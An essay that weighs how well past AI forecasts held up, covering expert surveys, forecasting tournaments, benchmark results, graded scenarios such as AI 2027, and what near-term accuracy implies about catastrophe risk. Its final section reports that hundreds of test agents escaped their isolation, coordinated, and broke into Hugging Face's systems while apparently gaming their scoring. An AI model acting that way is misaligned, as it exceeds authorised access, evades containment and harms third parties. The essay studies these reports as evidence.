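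A forecaster can be consistent and still predict, year after year, that AI is twenty years away. If she gives AI a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, her median date will always be twenty years ahead, and by her own estimate there is a one in eight chance that sixty years will pass without it. Most of the early predictors gave a date but no probability, so nobody can tell whether they were unlucky in this way or wrong.

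AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* disputes the common view that past forecasts were unreasonably optimistic. It finds that forecasts have looked fairly similar over time, apart from a handful of very early ones. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), most people Donald Michie polled at a London lecture series in 1972 thought that something like human-level AI would take fifty years or more. That poll did well, since such AI had not arrived by 2022.

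In later surveys, the median date experts gave moved from 2040 in 2012 to 2060 in the 2019 survey that *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median then moved 13 years closer, to 2047, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period in which ChatGPT came out. Different people answered each survey and the definitions varied, so part of the movement may have nothing to do with AI. The 2047 date was also 24 years away when the experts gave it, close to the distance Armstrong and Sotala had found most common.

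### Test scores

The best-documented forecasts come from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI before 2100 and superforecasters gave about 0.4%. The tournament had 169 participants and 172 questions, 38 of which now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that both groups assigned to results AI systems later achieved.

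| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But all four resulted from rapid progress in language models. Treated as a single observation, they favour the experts by only about 2.5 to 1.

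Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In both AI and climate technology, the experts expected more progress in their own field than the superforecasters did, but this made them more accurate only in AI. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

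Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no sign that it beat the trend rule.

In an earlier contest, the groups ranked in the opposite order. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that in 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, had professional forecasters predict progress on MATH and MMLU. They guessed too low, and did so again in a follow-up for 2023, but AI experts guessed lower still. Forecasts were too low in both contests, but the results don't show which group is more reliable.

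People who expect fast progress have made smaller errors. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* draws on a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Question | Value at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
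| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

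These forecasters were nearly exact on two tests, too low on two and too high on one. By the time some of them answered, OpenAI's o3 model had raised the starting values for FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified to 24% and about 72%. The forecasters did worse outside the tests, underestimating revenue by almost half and overestimating public concern threefold. Many had assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, as it had before, but it grew nearly fivefold from a corrected starting figure of $6.4 billion.

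The one overestimate of a test score, on SWE-bench Verified, may be partly due to flaws in the test. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the test's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the test, so a model that solved all the others would score about 84%. The median forecast of 88% was therefore barely reachable unless a model had been trained on the expected answers. OpenAI found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

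*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) describes similar problems across the field. Its author set out to forecast AI milestones but ended up auditing the data, because new versions of a benchmark sometimes changed the scale, testers changed their procedures, and many data points came from the same few sources.

A small test can also make a forecast look worse than it was. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel to forecast the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from one calendar quarter.

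A reader pointed out that this set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would get at least five out of 15 about one time in twenty. If five such models took the test independently, there is a 22% chance that at least one would score that high. The panel's question counts the best score by any model, so it favours lucky results, much as choosing the best-looking plan does. The experts were still wrong on the question they answered, and they probably underestimated the models' ability too. But one result on 15 problems doesn't show that AI had made five years' progress in a few weeks.

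### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

*2025 in AI predictions* also lists several forecasts that overestimated progress. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, a prediction the list grades as mostly false. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that during 2025 one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous open questions in mathematics, but none did.

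Forecasts about jobs and everyday use have gone wrong in much the same way. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would read scans better than they could. Hospitals still employ radiologists in large numbers. In 2019 Musk promised a million self-driving taxis on the road the following year. By the end of 2020 Tesla had none in service, although its competitor Waymo was carrying passengers without a driver in part of Phoenix. Both men saw that a technology was becoming feasible but expected it to spread much too soon.

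The most detailed forecast to predict faster progress than has occurred is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over programming at a leading company early in 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of that year. Lifland said in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that a vague story is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people specific claims to examine. He and his colleagues tried to make their scenario as plausible as they could at that level of detail.

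The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as predicted. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%.

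The 65% figure depends on several choices by the graders, who were also the forecasters. Because seven of their fifteen predictions concerned computing power, they averaged within categories before averaging across them. A plain average of the fifteen gives 75%, and the median is 84%. They had also published a graph that misstated their model's forecast for the length of programming task that AI can complete. Progress on that measure was at 66% of the pace shown on the graph but 104% of the pace the model implied.

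In August 2026 they graded the scenario again. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts actual progress at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, and Kokotajlo uses 75%. This time they left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, so the new figures are not directly comparable with the earlier 65%. The clearest misses were political and social. The Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects as the scenario described, AI companies were less secure than predicted, and public attention had not grown, at least by the survey they had chosen. Epoch AI's forecasters had also wrongly predicted that public attention would grow.

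A scenario has done well as a near-term forecast if events have moved at three-quarters of its predicted pace for sixteen months. But its most disputed claims, that AI will automate AI research and become superintelligent within about a year, are about a period that has not arrived. Someone who expects progress to stall in 2028 could have predicted much the same data so far, just as someone who expected a century of growth could have matched the early part of the curves in *The Limits to Growth*.

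The main uncertainty is how much AI already speeds up the people who build it. A controlled trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that programmers using tools from early 2025 took longer with AI than without it. A later METR study found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because keen users of AI were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of four times. The AI Futures Project told a reader that its forecast of the speed-up had scored badly mainly because its estimate of the starting point was too high. If forecasters can't agree on the present speed-up to within a factor of three, they can't predict the 2028 figure much more precisely.

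Forecasters have moved their dates for advanced AI both later and earlier. The dates moved later over 2025, but the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for fully automated programming then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the date for "weakly general AI" moved from 2027 to February 2028, the figure in *Futures of Intelligence* (2026), and was August 2028 by late July. Over the same months, the site's date for the first general AI moved earlier, from July 2033 to October 2032. None of these forecasts has failed yet, and a median date should move later anyway when time passes without the event.

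### Forecasts that were too slow

Kokotajlo made an earlier forecast in 2021, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises it lavishly, though Scott Alexander, who wrote that post, also helped write *AI 2027*. The misses the post mentions follow a familiar pattern of predicting capabilities too late and social effects too early. American limits on chip exports and an AI that beat people at the board game Diplomacy both came in 2022, earlier than Kokotajlo had predicted, while the wave of AI propaganda he expected did not come.

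The researcher Ajeya Cotra's much more elaborate forecast, based on the computing power of the brain, was too slow because of a single input, according to an account by Alexander that a reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quoted. Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become. But she assumed that better algorithms would make AI 30% more efficient each year, when the gain was about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year multiplies efficiency by 3.7 and 200% a year by 243. Her figure came mainly from a study of an easy image-recognition task on which researchers had already made most of the simple improvements. She had said she was least sure of this input.

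A set of predictions from January 2026 has held up better than its author thinks. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores predictions about ten tasks. The author had given AI about an 80% chance of doing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of the other five. By mid-August, AI systems had done two of the five likelier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably done a third, writing a passable simple video game. Nobody had found a clear case of AI doing the other two, organising a child's birthday party and making a coherent four-minute film. Of the five harder tasks, only writing a publishable mathematics paper had arguably been done, and planning a wedding clearly had not.

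The author concludes that milestones are arriving 30 to 50% faster than predicted. But if the predicted probabilities were perfectly calibrated, we would expect AI to complete four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December. By August, it had completed three or four of the easier tasks and perhaps one of the harder ones. The probabilities may therefore turn out about right, even if the tasks came early in the year. The author also notes that the chosen tasks were easy to specify, and that such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

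### What short-term accuracy says about catastrophe

So far, people who forecast AI well in the short run don't agree about the danger. If they did, their agreement would be useful evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about long-term risks, including the risk from AI. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later.

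The lack of a correlation is weak evidence against a link, because only some of the 38 questions were about AI and participants often gave similar answers to them. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quoted its report as finding that the people most and least worried about AI agreed to a surprisingly high degree on 45 shorter-run questions. Near-term expectations also explained little of the disagreement about risk in the 2023 adversarial collaboration.

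The superforecasters' low guesses about AI progress count somewhat against their low estimates of risk. A superforecaster might, for example, reach 0.4% by combining a 40% chance that very capable AI arrives this century with a 1% chance that it then causes extinction. If she became certain that it would arrive, her estimate would rise to only 1%, a third of the experts' 3%. The rest of the gap comes from different views about what such an AI would do, which test scores don't measure.

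Some of the tournament's other results suggest that the risk estimates reflect more than knowledge of AI. Participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for engineered diseases and nuclear war. Those who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates for all the risks, though predicting answers is a different skill from predicting events. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common. Members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the organisers asked for odds instead of percentages. One of the institute's staff expected the effect to be smaller among experts and superforecasters, but nobody had tested this.

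### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

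People worried about catastrophe can point out that hundreds of AI systems worked together on an attack nobody had authorised, and that their developer failed to contain them. A sceptic can reply that OpenAI had set the agents a hacking task behind a faulty barrier, that they were chasing a score like the boat in the racing game, and that people found out and stopped them. Both descriptions fit METR's findings. How much the attack should change anyone's mind depends on how likely it would have seemed beforehand under each view.

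The figures in this example are invented. They show what someone who had divided her belief among three views should think after the attack.

| View | Belief before | Chance it gave to such an attack | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents stay within what people ask of them | 40% | 5% | 6% |
| They overstep, but developers will learn to prevent it | 50% | 50% | 76% |
| They overstep, and this will end in catastrophe | 10% | 60% | 18% |

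Her belief in catastrophe nearly doubles, but almost all of the increase comes from the first view becoming much less likely. The attack favours catastrophe over the other remaining view by only 1.2 to 1, because both led her to expect incidents.

The attack would be stronger evidence if someone on the worried side had predicted something that the second view makes unlikely, such as agents that resist being stopped or keep overstepping after developers have trained them not to. Someone who trusts developers to fix the problem would have had to predict that unauthorised actions become rarer per task as systems become more capable. The 2023 collaboration's question about copying and avoiding shutdown comes close to this kind of prediction, but a break-in alone does not answer it.

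*AI 2027* shows how easily a worried forecaster could also have explained the absence of incidents. It predicted that by late 2025 AI systems in ordinary use would no longer misbehave as badly as some had in 2023 and 2024, but that researchers would remain unsure whether the good behaviour was more than superficial. On this account, AI systems could behave well and still be dangerous. When the authors graded the prediction, they listed one possible counterexample, the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025. A reader complained that nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned until something goes seriously wrong.

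Only forecasts made before the attack can be tested against it. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) carries a note that it was recorded on 3 July, about a week earlier, so that viewers know what its makers could not have taken into account. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), written by a sceptic, predicts that "nothing particularly scary" will happen by the end of 2027, beyond the hype-driven scariness already present in 2025. Whether the attack has already refuted this depends on what the writer finds scary. A more specific prediction, that no AI agents would break into a company nobody had told them to attack, would have failed in July.
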